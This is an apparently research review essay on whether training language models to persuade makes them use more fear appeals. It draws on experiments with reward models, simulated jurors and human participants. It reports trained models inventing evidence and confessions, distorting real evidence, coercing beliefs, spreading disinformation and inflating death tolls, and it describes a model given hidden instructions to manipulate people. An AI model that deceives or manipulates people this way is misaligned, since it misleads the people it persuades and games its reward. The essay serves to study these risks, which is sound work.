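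The counts do help show how often a model writes factual messages before any persuasion training. In the invented cases earlier, factual messages displaced fear appeals only if the starting model already wrote enough of them. Hackenburg and colleagues extracted 466,769 claims from 668,823 messages, or about seven claims for every ten messages. Facts are clearly not so rare a tactic that training would have to find them by chance.

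A human campaigner has to look up figures, but a model can produce them as quickly as it can write a warning, so fear appeals have less of an advantage over factual arguments in a model's drafts than in a campaigner's.

Facts may compete less strongly with fear appeals in short messages. Conversations were more persuasive than 200-word messages from the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. One reason may be that conversations have more room for facts. A two-line advertisement has little room for them, but it can still fit a fear appeal such as "it could be cancer".

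Attention could also matter. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people outside a survey would choose to sit through a long, demanding political discussion with an AI. Their participants averaged seven turns even though they could stop after two and still be paid, so they weren't staying only for the fee. But where people can easily scroll past a message, a warning might do better against a list of figures than it would in a nine-minute conversation.

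### What the reward model picked

The same experiments tested two kinds of persuasion training. Using a reward model to pick the best of 12 drafts raised the persuasiveness of open models by 2.32 points from a baseline of 7.3. The largest gain from any training was 51%. Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, went from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Fine-tuning on successful conversations added only 0.26 points, which could easily be chance.

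Commercial models gained much less from selection, about 0.63 points on a base of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the models' drafts may be too similar. If all 12 drafts make the same argument in the same tone, picking the best one adds little persuasive power and could not do much to change the share of fear appeals.

In the open models, selection also raised the number of claims by 1.15 per conversation. This fits the idea that facts persuade, but at 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would explain only about 0.35 points, or 15% of the gain. The estimate is crude, because the 0.30 figure comes from comparing strategies and may not apply to selection. Still, most of the gain probably came from something other than the number of claims. The reward model may have given higher scores to claims that were more relevant, or to replies that were clearer, warmer or more alarming.

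We don't know which, because the main analysis did not code the replies for fear. A researcher with the rejected drafts could directly measure how selection affects fear, using a reward based on real people's opinions.

Even then, the answer might understate what selection can do. The reward model always chose between drafts written under the same instructions, so it could never pick, for example, a frightening "crisis" argument over calm statistics written under the information instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues expect that choosing across strategies would have made selection more persuasive. It would also have given fear appeals more chances to be chosen or rejected.

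### More claims, less accuracy

A version of GPT-4o with web search rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. Overall, 81% scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate. Accuracy was lower where the models were most persuasive. With the information instructions, 62% of the March 2025 GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Selection by the reward model cut accuracy in open models by about two percentage points, while fine-tuning on successful conversations raised it by almost five.

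Hackenburg and colleagues then used machine learning to find the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions, training and personal data about the participant. Those combinations moved opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start. They also produced an average of 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30% (about seven) were inaccurate. Across all conversations, the average was 5.6 claims, of which 16% (about one) were inaccurate.

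The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. In one experiment, researchers told some copies of a large Llama model to make up evidence whenever that would work better than the truth. These copies made slightly more inaccurate claims than copies given the ordinary information instructions, but were no more persuasive. Across the other conditions, inaccurate claims also weren't associated with more persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

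Inaccurate claims about a danger usually exaggerate it. If the reward favours messages with many claims, and some of those claims overstate how likely a terrorist attack is, exaggerated fear appeals could spread without making messages more persuasive. They would be a side effect of training for facts, just as deference to the user was a side effect of training for correct answers in the arithmetic experiment described earlier.

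### Voters and quiz-takers

The voter experiments that Akbulut and colleagues cite, from *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* by Lin and colleagues (2025), offer some support for the finding about facts. They make it less likely that the finding was specific to British participants or to one team's instructions, though some of the facts about candidates may have been frightening too.

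Comparisons with human persuaders are harder to interpret. In *When large language models are more persuasive than incentivized humans, and why* (2026), Schoenegger and colleagues found that models can out-persuade people who are paid to succeed. Their first experiment measured how often quiz-takers followed the persuader's advice. A quiz question gives people little to fear, so the models' advantage there has little bearing on fear appeals.

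Models don't always persuade better than people, either. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants, including that quiz experiment. The average difference between models and people was not significant (g = 0.02, where g is a measure closely related to d). If quick access to facts were decisive, models should have won more often. But five of the seven studies used GPT-4 or an older model, and four used a single message of under 500 words, which leaves less room for facts.

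The results varied a lot between studies. Hölbling and colleagues examined whether the choice of model, the topic or the use of a conversational format explained the differences. They didn't record how emotional the messages were, so their analysis can't show whether fear helped either side.

### Telling a model to manipulate

The DeepMind experiments come closer, because Akbulut and colleagues counted appeals to fear. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people, covering public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India. In each experiment, roughly a third of the participants talked to a Gemini 3 Pro model with a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative cues. Another third talked to the same model with the same goal, but without those instructions and with one not to deceive or make things up. The rest read cards with one-sided arguments instead of talking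 to an AI.

In the policy experiments, participants rated a proposal from 0 to 100 before and after. Those who began neutral or on the model's side counted as having a stronger belief if they moved at least halfway from their starting point to the end of the scale. Those who began on the other side counted as having flipped if they crossed the midpoint. Participants could then agree to sign a petition, or give up part of a bonus payment to a campaign group. (The groups were fictional, as the researchers explained afterwards.) The outcomes, calculated from the published counts, were as follows:

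| Group | Replies with a cue | Stronger belief | Flipped belief | Agreed to sign | Agreed to donate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model told to manipulate | 30.3% | 56% | 49% | 40% | 15% |
| Model given only a goal | 8.8% | 55% | 46% | 39% | 15% |
| Cards | not measured | 47% | 31% | 34% | 12% |

Talking to the model beat reading the cards on every measure except donations, where the difference could be chance. Telling the model to manipulate people more than tripled the share of replies with a cue but did not significantly change any of the four outcomes. Participants barely seemed to notice the manipulation. They rated the manipulative version 3.5 out of 5 for balance and the other version 3.7, and found the two equally helpful.

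Because the researchers assigned people to groups at random, this is good evidence that combining manipulative cues adds little persuasive effect in political conversations. It is weaker evidence about fear, because the instructions covered eight cues at once, including guilt, false promises and social pressure, and a benefit from one could have hidden the harm from another. The experiment could also have missed a modest effect. A rough calculation from the counts puts the true difference in flipped beliefs anywhere from 3 points in favour of the honest version to 10 points in favour of the manipulative one.

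Outside politics, instructing the model to manipulate people sometimes made it more persuasive. In finance, 49% of participants strengthened their preference for a fund when the model had those instructions, compared with 42% when it had only a goal. In health, participants chose between two fictional food supplements, one of them stronger but with worse or less certain side effects. Among those who had preferred the supplement the model wasn't promoting, 55% switched when it had instructions to manipulate, compared with 41% when it had only a goal.

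Side effects are an obvious subject for a warning, so fear may have contributed to that 14-point gap. But Akbulut and colleagues counted cues only in the policy conversations, because that was where they had validated their counting model. We can't tell whether the health conversations contained more appeals to fear or more false promises about sleep.

Another possible explanation is that the instructions to manipulate simply made the conversation livelier. When given only a goal, the health model did no better than the cards at flipping beliefs and worse at strengthening them. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that its safety training made it stick closely to its script on medical topics. Participants found it repetitive and rated its knowledge 2.8 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for the manipulative version.

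### How a goal changes the starting point

The policy conversations also give a rough baseline for measuring drift. When the model was given only a goal, at most 8.8% of its replies appealed to fear, because only 8.8% contained a cue of any kind. Accurate warnings don't count as cues, so they could have been much more common.

Akbulut and colleagues also ran conversations in which another language model played the participant. Unlike the human experiments, these included a comparison model instructed to help the participant reach a decision. Manipulative cues appeared in 1.9% of that model's replies, compared with 22.3% when the model had a persuasive goal and 64.5% when it was also instructed to manipulate. Appeals to fear were among the more frequent cues in both of those groups. Giving a model a persuasive goal, without any training or mention of tactics, therefore made replies with manipulative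 cues about twelve times as common.

The model used manipulative cues in 22.3% of its replies to simulated participants and 8.8% of its replies to real ones. Akbulut and colleagues attribute this to differences in how the two groups behave in conversation. Two of the four characters that the simulated participants played had instructions to challenge the model's suggestions. If the model uses more manipulative cues when someone argues back, that would help explain the gap, but it would also make the next result much harder to interpret.

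### Fear went with less persuasion

People who encountered an appeal to fear in these conversations were less likely to change their minds, and the same was true of appeals to guilt. Two other cues, blaming or disparaging an out-group and casting doubt on sources such as the news media, were positively correlated with belief change. No cue was significantly correlated with petitions or donations, so fear was linked to weaker persuasion only for beliefs, not for behaviour.

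This is the most direct evidence here on fear in conversations with AI. It suggests that persuasion training would make exaggerated fear appeals rarer, though there are several reasons to be cautious about that conclusion.

To begin with, the model chose when to appeal to fear, and it may have done so with people who were already resisting. Suppose it talks to 100 receptive people and 100 resistant ones, and fear helps a little with both:

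| | Receptive | Resistant |
|---|---|---|
| Change their minds without an appeal to fear | 60% | 20% |
| Change their minds with one | 65% | 25% |
| Meet an appeal to fear | 10% | 50% |

Of the 60 people who meet an appeal to fear, 19 change their minds (32%), compared with 64 of the 140 who don't meet one (46%). Fear appeals raise the chance that someone changes their mind by 5 percentage points, but the rate is 14 points lower among people who meet them because the model uses them in the hardest cases.

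The published results can't rule this out, but they do include some evidence against it. If the model used manipulation whenever people resisted, the correlations for blame and doubt should also have been negative, and they were positive. Perhaps the model used different cues on different people. The topic may also have mattered. Blame comes easily in an argument about tax breaks for private schools, and fear in one about facial recognition, and people may have been more willing to change their minds about schools.

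Country is another possible confounder. In the policy experiments, Indian participants were less likely than others to strengthen their beliefs but more likely to sign or donate. If the model appealed to fear more often in India, the correlation would partly reflect differences between Indian and other participants.

Some of the correlations may also be due to chance, which is a smaller but real concern. Eight cues and four outcomes allow up to 32 correlations, though Akbulut and colleagues left out cues that appeared too rarely. At the usual 5% threshold, 32 tests would produce one or two significant results on average even if no cue had any effect. The researchers corrected for this when they compared the groups, but don't report doing so for the correlations.

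The labels contain some noise. Experts who labelled a small set of difficult replies agreed with the model's labels only slightly more than chance (0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed with ordinary people's labels even less, at −0.05. Random errors usually pull a correlation toward zero, so they are unlikely to explain the negative result. Systematic errors could explain it. If the model tended to label any heated exchange as containing fear, it would have picked out conversations that were already going badly.

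Finally, the comparison was between exaggerated warnings and everything else, honest warnings included, so people may have resisted the exaggeration more than the fear.

### A misleading correlation can still train a model

A reward model trained on past conversations learns whatever predicts success, so it could score appeals to fear lower because they correlate with failure, even if they don't cause it.

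In the invented example, 30% of the people received a fear appeal. Suppose the reward is 1 for each person who changes their mind and 0 for everyone else, and β is again 0.1. If the reward reflected fear's true effect, ideal training would raise that share to about 39%. If the reward came from a reward model that had learned the misleading 14-point gap, training would cut the share to about 11%. The language model would use fear appeals less often and persuade fewer people, while its predicted reward went up.

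The reward model that Hackenburg and colleagues built is partly protected against this. Its input included the conversation so far, so it could account for any objections the participant had already raised. For about half of the training conversations, the input also included the participant's initial attitude and reasons. This information should reduce the error, although people don't always voice their doubts before those doubts harden.

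A developer could remove most of the problem by randomly giving people either a frightening reply or a calm one, with equally accurate facts, at the same point in a conversation. The two groups would then be alike on average, so any difference in how much they changed their minds would be due to the fear.

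## What persuasion training has done to models

Several teams have trained models to persuade and compared their behaviour before and after training. The trained models often learned shortcuts, most clearly inventing facts. Nobody has counted fear appeals across a training run, so the evidence about them comes from similar tactics.

### Prosecutors who invented evidence

The courtroom experiment by Wei and colleagues gives the most detailed picture. They used Old Bailey cases from 1674 to 1913, each with a fixed list of evidence, which makes invented facts easy to spot. They trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 8 billion weights, on 1,121 cases and tested them on 100 others. A larger Qwen model played the juror, who began either neutral (a 50% belief in guilt) or stubborn (10%).

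After 100 training steps, the prosecutors were much more persuasive. Against the stubborn juror, the average shift in belief rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one. A juror who starts at 0.1 and shifts by 0.86 ends up 96% sure of guilt, so there was hardly any room left to improve.

The average number of different misaligned strategies the prosecutors used per game also rose by more than 25%. Against the stubborn juror, they went from inventing about one claim per game to more than six. They also distorted real evidence more often, and more often told the juror what to believe, which Wei and colleagues call "belief coercion".

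In one case, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's clothes. After the first round, the juror put the chance of guilt at 45%. The trained prosecutor then announced two new pieces of evidence, a handwritten confession and surveillance video from the pub where the men had met. Neither was on the evidence list, and surveillance video did not exist at the time of the trial, which took place before 1914.

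The prosecutor was instructed to be honest, but the juror was told that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true, and there was no defence lawyer to object. An invented confession therefore counted as much as a real one. Training could also easily reinforce invention, because the untrained models already invented evidence about once per game.

Belief coercion might work less well on people than on a simulated juror. One trained prosecutor put the probability of guilt at 98% or higher and left no room for another interpretation, which sounds a lot like the controlling language that makes human readers angry and argumentative. The simulated juror could hardly take offence, and belief coercion was among the strategies most strongly associated with a high final belief. If people would have resented it, the reward did not account for their resistance.

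Wei and colleagues also tested whether the models could recognise claims they had invented. They collected 100 such claims from each model at the start, middle and end of training, and asked the models whether each claim was true. Claims from later in training were easier to identify as false, but the later models were worse at identifying them. The models also made more mistakes when the question came in the middle of a trial than when it came on its own. So a model trained this way could exaggerate a danger and be unable to recognise the exaggeration when asked about it.

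### Threats and negative emotion

In this scheme, a fear appeal could be classed as a threat, which counts as misaligned, or as an appeal to negative emotion, which doesn't. Wei and colleagues published training curves only for the misaligned strategies, so the curves don't show whether appeals to negative emotion became more common.

Threats do not seem to have become a major tactic. Wei and colleagues don't list them among the strategies that grew most or among the six misaligned strategies the models used most.

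In a separate analysis of 8,800 games with the stubborn juror, Wei and colleagues measured how strongly each of the 42 strategies was associated with the juror's final belief. Some games included instructions to use one particular strategy. They adjusted for case difficulty, the model and the instructions. Misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information had some of the strongest positive associations. Among the acceptable strategies, they single out logical appeal and anchoring (giving the juror an early reference point) as also associated with higher belief. They don't single out negative emotion.

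Fear appeals were unlikely to work in this courtroom. A prosecutor could use one, for example by saying "Acquit this man and he will be in someone else's house tomorrow night." But the prosecutor was told that the judge would act only on evidence, and the stubborn juror was told to discount merely rhetorical arguments. A model that learned to avoid fear appeals here might have learned about these instructions without learning anything about people.

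Training models as prosecutors also changed how they behaved in other roles. Wei and colleagues had the trained models play a seller inviting a buyer to view a house and a nutritionist advising a tired patient. The models had not been trained on either task, yet they used more misaligned strategies than before the prosecutor training, and the larger model invented more than twice as many claims. Health advice is a natural place for a fear appeal, so these conversations would be worth coding for fear too. If training taught a model to frighten people in one setting, it might well do so in others.

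The coding has had only a limited check. Computer science PhD students reviewed a language model's verdicts on 30 games and agreed with 95% of them. They could see the verdicts as they worked, which tends to raise agreement. None of the 30 games came from a model trained on belief change alone, and the students checked only the misaligned strategies. Anyone using the same judge to count appeals to negative emotion would have to validate it first.

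### Selling, campaigning and posting

El and Zou used settings closer to ordinary persuasion, in which models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. GPT-4o-mini simulated the audience. El and Zou trained the models on the messages this audience preferred. In another version, called text feedback, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments.

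El and Zou then had each trained model compete against its untrained self on 1,024 new products, candidates or stories. These are the results for text feedback, where 50% would mean that training had made no difference to the win rate:

| Task and problem | Qwen: wins | Qwen: messages with the problem | Llama: wins | Llama: messages with the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
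| Elections: populism | 53.0% | 26.7% → 29.9% | 54.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Elections: disinformation | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media: encouraging harmful behaviour | 57.5% | 1.6% → 1.9% | 52.4% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Nine of the ten problem rates rose. The best-known figures from this work are the pairs in its abstract, such as a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. But the pairs for sales and elections combine the gain from one training run with the rise in problems from another, so the table is more reliable.

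Several of the increases are small. Qwen's rate of misrepresentation in sales rose by about 40%, but only from roughly 9 pitches to 13, which could easily be chance. Its sales barely improved, so there is no sign that the extra misrepresentation helped. Qwen's social media disinformation rose from about 17 posts to 49, an increase much too large to be chance.

Populism is the category most likely to include fear, though a populist message need not be frightening. Its rise is also uncertain. If the models wrote one statement per candidate, populist statements rose from about 273 to 306 for Qwen and from 236 to 256 for Llama. If the statements were independent, chance alone would produce a combined difference this large about 6% of the time.

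One social media example comes closer to a fear appeal. After training, a model inflated the number of deaths reported in a news article, making the danger look greater than the facts support. The model had learned to exaggerate a threat, which is half of a fear appeal, but the post counts as one only if it also tells readers how to stay safe.

Models told to sell, but not trained to persuade, seem to prefer praise. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), models instructed to promote sponsored books used superlatives and emotional language 96 percentage points more often for those books than for others, while outright false claims were only 3 points more common. But they also gave caveats, warnings or other discouraging remarks 55 points more often for unsponsored books. Warning people off the alternatives resembles a fear appeal, although little is at stake in choosing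 a book. A model promoting a medicine could warn people about the side effects of its alternatives in the same way.

### Counting tactics before and after

*On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring drift. The researchers trained three open models to convince another language model of false facts, for example that the writer Eugen Roth worked in Paris rather than Munich. The models wrote messages using 11 psychological strategies, or none. The researchers then used preference optimization to train the models to favour the messages that had convinced the other model.

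Ju and colleagues gave each model the same 1,919 test prompts before and after training, without telling it which strategy to use. GPT-4o then named the one strategy that best described each message. None of the 11 strategies is fear, but three are related to it. Framing highlights losses, emotional consequences or moral angles. Affective forecasting suggests that people who disagree will feel regret, anxiety or exclusion. Scarcity plays on the fear of missing out. Here is how many messages used each of them, with three other strategies for comparison:

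| Strategy | Llama | Qwen | Falcon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 62 → 74 | 179 → 254 | 229 → 343 |
| Affective forecasting | 12 → 16 | 59 → 70 | 61 → 71 |
| Scarcity | 8 → 22 | 9 → 20 | 7 → 4 |
| Argument quality | 1,357 → 1,295 | 305 → 271 | 334 → 292 |
| Flattery | 213 → 207 | 501 → 464 | 566 → 343 |
| Repetition | 9 → 24 | 9 → 33 | 0 → 5 |

Framing rose by about 4 percentage points in Qwen and 6 in Falcon, which is more than chance would explain. The rises in affective forecasting could be due to chance, even with the three models combined. The framing result is the best evidence so far for the prediction that persuasion training increases fear appeals.

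It is unclear how much of the framing involved danger. Nothing bad happens to a listener who refuses to believe that Roth worked in Paris, so a true fear appeal would make little sense. The models may have used more moral language instead. GPT-4o could also label a message "other", and the number of Falcon messages with that label rose from 72 to 207. Those messages may or may not include appeals to fear.

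The rise in framing may also have little to do with how well framing works. Ju and colleagues measured how often each strategy succeeded when they told a model to use it. Before training, Qwen succeeded 39.8% of the time with framing and 44.4% with no strategy. Only flattery did worse than framing. Yet Qwen's use of framing increased more than its use of any other strategy, while repetition, the most successful at 55.3%, appeared in only 24 more messages.

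One possible reason is that the instructions for every strategy also asked for an "emotionally effective" message. If the messages without a strategy had no such instruction, training would have reinforced emotional wording whenever a strategy message beat one of them. The wording would have spread because it accompanied success, as deference to the user did in the arithmetic experiment described earlier. GPT-4o might then have labelled some of the emotional messages as framing.

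Training also did little to make the models more persuasive when they chose their own strategies. Llama's success rate rose from 29.0% to 30.2% and Falcon's from 68.1% to 69.6%. Qwen used more framing after training, but its success rate fell from 44.4% to 40.8%.

### Warnings in a trained model's answers

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* includes a few sample conversations from before and after reinforcement learning. In one, the model had to argue against banning smartphones and social media for children under 16. Before training, it wrote almost entirely about benefits, such as digital citizenship and access to educational resources. After training with one algorithm, it warned that a ban could lead children to use phones in secret, where parents can't monitor them, and to take more risks and see more adult content.

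That is a mild fear appeal, because it describes harm to children if the listener rejects the model's advice. A version trained with a second algorithm argued the same case with far less emphasis on what a ban might cause, and relied mainly on education, parental guidance and references to research.

One conversation can't establish a trend, and the trained models' answers were also much longer, which left more room for every kind of argument. In a wider analysis of untrained models, the most common strategies were evidence, credibility and impact, and Cheng and You conclude that models persuade mainly by revealing information. But a warning about what a ban would do is also information, and it would probably count as evidence or impact in a coding scheme with no category for fear.

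### Training on arguments that moved people

All the training described so far in this section used language models' reactions. Dalmiere and colleagues instead trained models on arguments rated by human readers, then tested the models on 835 American adults. Each person read texts on ten political questions, including whether Puerto Rico should become a state and whether the penny should stay in circulation, and rated their position before and after each text. The models tailored their texts to each reader's background and values.

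Fine-tuning a model on persuasive arguments made it more persuasive (d = 0.30). Adding preference optimization made almost no further difference (d = 0.03). The average attitude change was 0.185 with it and 0.178 without it. GPT-4, which had none of this training, was no more persuasive than a neutral text.

The preference result doesn't rule out a useful gain. With about 175 people in each group, the 95% interval for d is roughly −0.18 to 0.24. The preference pairs came from the same collection of arguments as the fine-tuning, so the model may have had little left to learn from them. Dalmiere and colleagues list the lack of preregistration as a limitation.

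The researchers didn't code the texts for fear either. The fine-tuned model could have become more persuasive by learning to cite more evidence, sound more confident or warn of worse consequences. Preference optimization could have changed the model's style without changing how well it persuaded, as seems to have happened with Qwen's framing. Coding the texts from before and after each stage would show how that stage changed the writing, and the readers' reactions are already recorded.

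The results varied widely by topic. Attitudes moved most on statehood for Washington, DC and Puerto Rico (0.22) and hardly at all on whether social networks make people stupid (0.02). Dalmiere and colleagues suggest that people already have firm opinions on subjects they know from daily life. If so, models trained this way might learn that warnings work on unfamiliar dangers but not on familiar ones. That would fit the old experiment in which warnings worked much better for a fictional drug than for marijuana.

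### How well simulated audiences stand in for people

Most of these models learned from simulated receivers, so their habits will reflect whatever persuades a language model. Some evidence suggests that this also persuades people. El and Zou showed people pairs of product descriptions, one from their trained Llama model and one from the untrained version. People preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). The simulated customers had preferred it 55.9% of the time.

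The two figures are very close, but they are averages, so people and simulated customers could have liked different descriptions for different reasons. El and Zou also ran this check for only one model and one task, and descriptions of electronics rarely give anyone a reason to be afraid.

Other comparisons are less reassuring. Cheng and You cite a 2024 study by researchers at Anthropic, in which a model's ratings of how persuasive arguments were did not correlate well with people's judgements. In Cheng and You's own check, 45 people read conversations and mostly judged that the simulated receiver's opinion had changed by a reasonable amount in a reasonable direction. The reactions therefore looked plausible, but people can find a reaction plausible without sharing it.

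Simulated receivers also differ a lot in how easily they are persuaded. Cheng and You had DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, write a single persuasive message to each of several receivers, which answered on a seven-point scale. The average shift was 0.23 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.48 points for Mistral 7B. At most one of these can be a good stand-in for a typical person. A developer who picks the more easily persuaded receiver may end up rewarding tactics that most people would ignore.

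Training seems to do more than exploit the quirks of one receiver, though. Cheng and You trained their small model against Llama, and in three-round conversations its average effect on Llama rose from 0.21 to 0.38. Its effect on Mistral, which was not used in training, rose from 1.34 to as much as 1.67. Wei and colleagues found a similar trade-off between persuasion and misconduct when they used DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the juror. But language models learn from much of the same text, so several could share a weakness that people don't have.

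The audience can change the persuader's behaviour too. In experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, Gemini used manipulative cues far more often with simulated participants than with real ones. Training acts on what a model tries, so if a model made more appeals to fear with a simulated audience, training would have more of them to reinforce or discourage.

None of these checks used frightening messages. A good test would repeat some of the old fear appeal experiments with simulated readers. In people, fear appeals work about twice as well with an efficacy statement as without one, and much better for cancer than for the environment. If a simulated audience reproduced those patterns, its reactions to fear appeals would be more believable. Ideally the test would also include new experiments with unpublished results, because a language model may have read about the old ones.

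Wei and colleagues accept that their juror may not respond as people would. They suggest making simulated receivers more human by building on *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), which also supplied their courtroom cases.

### Whether fear is a shortcut

A shortcut here is a tactic that earns reward without doing what the developer wanted. Inventing evidence clearly became a shortcut in the courtroom, and social media training produced another in one of the two models. Nobody has yet shown that fear is a shortcut. The rise in framing, the inflated death toll and the warning about a phone ban all suggest a drift toward fear, but each has a good alternative explanation. Threats were not prominent in the courtroom, which is evidence against such a drift, but the instructions there could explain that.

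Training may also have favored invented facts over fear appeals because inventing facts was easier or earned more reward. This could hide a tendency to use fear. Suppose 10% of a model's messages contain invented facts and earn a reward of 0.4, another 10% are fear appeals and earn 0.2, and the rest earn 0. With β at 0.1, ideal training would raise the share of invented facts to 78%, while fear appeals would rise only to about 11%, so a researcher would see almost no drift toward fear.

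Suppose the developer subtracts 0.3 from the reward for every message with an invented fact. The reward for those messages would fall to 0.1, and ideal training would give them a share of 15%. The share of fear appeals would rise to 41%, even though their reward and the audience had not changed. The runs in which Wei and colleagues penalized misaligned strategies are therefore the most worth checking for appeals to negative emotion, which carried no penalty.

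## How the rewarded outcome changes the answer

A frightening message can do well on one measure and badly on another, so the effect of training may depend on which measure a developer rewards. The clearest evidence comes from a climate experiment that measured four outcomes. Research on headlines, advertisements, campaign emails and donations covers other outcomes a developer could reward.

### More sharing, fewer trees

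In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested 11 methods, proposed by behavioural scientists, of encouraging people to care about climate change and act on it. They randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of the methods or to a control group, which read a passage from *Great Expectations*.

One method aimed to arouse negative emotions with a "doom and gloom" text and pictures. Participants rated how scared, angry, helpless and guilty they felt about the climate before and after reading it. According to the text, people who worried about polar bears and rising seas were "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible".

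Everyone then rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies. They also saw a post about how eating less meat and dairy cuts emissions, and said whether they would share it on social media. Finally, they did the dull task of searching pages of 60 numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. Each completed page paid for a real tree, up to eight trees.

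The gloomy text raised willingness to share by 12.1% (9.8 to 14.6), the largest gain of any method. But people who read it seem to have planted fewer trees than the control group. None of the 11 methods increased tree planting in the main analysis, and four appeared to reduce it.

The sharing result is unusually good evidence that fear helps, because the text was compared with ten other serious attempts at persuasion, not just a mild message. But the text was also meant to arouse guilt and anger, and it mainly described harm without recommending anything, so it was not a complete fear appeal.

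The choice of reward could determine whether training makes fear appeals more or less common. Suppose 10% of a model's climate messages are frightening, and they raise the chance that a reader shares a post by 12 percentage points. With β at 0.1, ideal training to maximize sharing would increase the proportion of frightening messages to about 27%. Now suppose the reward is the fraction of the eight trees a reader plants, and frightening messages lower it by 0.05 (an invented figure), or less than half a tree. Training would then reduce the proportion of frightening messages to about 6%.

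Sharing is a poor substitute for planting when comparing messages, which is what training does. A developer who compares people instead could easily miss this problem. In every group, people who were willing to share the post also planted more trees, probably because people who care about the climate tend to do both.

### Why the trees suffered

The drop in tree planting may have had little to do with fear. The four methods that seemed to reduce it also took the longest to complete, and participants who had spent several minutes on a text may have had less patience for a tedious task. Agreeing to share a post takes a second, so a lack of time would hardly affect it.

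When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time people spent on each method, some of the negative effects remained and five other methods, not including the gloomy text, had positive effects. The adjustment was exploratory and imperfect because people partly chose how long to spend. Someone who reads slowly and carefully may also be more willing to search for numbers.

One of the five also described floods and wildfires as threats to the country's way of life, then presented protecting the environment as patriotic. This is closer to a complete fear appeal than the gloomy text because it combines a threat with a recommendation, although its effect may have come from the patriotism.

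Another possible explanation is that reading about a catastrophe makes people feel helpless, so planting a few trees seems pointless. The task instructions did include an efficacy statement, telling everyone that planting trees is one of the best ways to fight climate change, but a single line may not be enough to counter a page of frightening text.

The cause matters less in training a model than in psychology. If long, frightening messages use up readers' patience, they are worse at getting people to act, so they would earn a lower reward when the reward is based on action. But the model might learn to write shorter warnings rather than fewer.

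The results also depended on the audience. Among people with low to moderate belief in climate change, the gloomy text appeared to reduce support for climate policies, even though it made sceptics more willing to share. Average belief in the whole sample was 85.7 out of 100, so the overall results mostly describe people who already believed in climate change.

Expert judgement may be a poor substitute for measuring behaviour. In a linked experiment, academics tried to predict the American results. They did better than the public on beliefs and policy support, but neither group accurately predicted the effects on tree planting.

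### Clicks on headlines

*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) tested the newsroom saying that bad news sells, using data from Upworthy, a website famous for its clickbait. Upworthy had randomly shown visitors different headlines for the same story and counted the clicks. After filtering, the analysis covered 12,448 of these experiments, with 53,699 headlines and about 2.8 million clicks.

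The researchers used word lists to measure how much of each headline was negative, positive or associated with a particular emotion. They had registered their predictions in advance. The percentages below show how the odds of a click changed when a headline's proportion of such words was one standard deviation higher:

| Type of word | Predicted clicks | Change in odds of a click |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | More | +1.5% |
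| Positive | Fewer | −0.8% |
| Sadness | More | +0.7% |
| Anger | More | No clear change |
| Fear | More | −0.7% |
| Joy | Fewer | −0.9% |

Negative words increased clicks, but fear words reduced them, contrary to the researchers' prediction. These findings are compatible because negative words don't always describe a danger. The most common ones in the sample were "wrong", "bad" and "awful".

The effects are tiny. The average headline got clicks from 1.39% of the people who saw it, so a 0.7% drop in that rate means about one click fewer for every 10,000 views. Other differences between headlines were much larger. Two headlines about the same story on children and cartoons both contained a negative word, but the one with "crushed" got clicks from 1.10% of viewers and the one with "troubling" from 0.66%.

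Counting fear words is also a poor way to measure fear appeals. A word list might group a headline about someone who conquered a fear of spiders with "It could be cancer," though only the second is frightening. Upworthy showed headlines to readers at random, but its editors chose the wording, so headlines with fear words may have had other features that readers disliked.

Even so, these results count against the idea that rewarding clicks would favour fear. A model trained on similar data might learn to write sad or outraged headlines, since combinations of emotions such as outrage and disapproval were associated with more clicks in an exploratory analysis.

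Fear may affect sharing differently from clicking. Robertson and colleagues point out that earlier research linked fear and anger to sharing, which is public and affects how others see us, whereas clicking is private. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* also reports a link between negativity and sharing, though negativity is broader than fear. Someone might avoid a frightening article but pass on a warning to friends. If so, rewarding shares could push a model toward fear appeals while rewarding clicks pushed it away from them, even though both count as "engagement".

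### What Meta did and did not measure

Meta's AdLlama, which rewrites advertisers' copy, is the clearest case of a company training a model on clicks. Its reward model learned from about seven million pairs of ads written by people, each shown on Facebook at least 2,000 times.

On new pairs of ads, the reward model picked the one with more clicks only about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That was still accurate enough to be useful. In the field test from February to April 2024, the share of views that led to a click rose from roughly 3.1% to 3.3%. Given the published standard error, the 6.7% relative gain could be anywhere from under 1% to about 13%.

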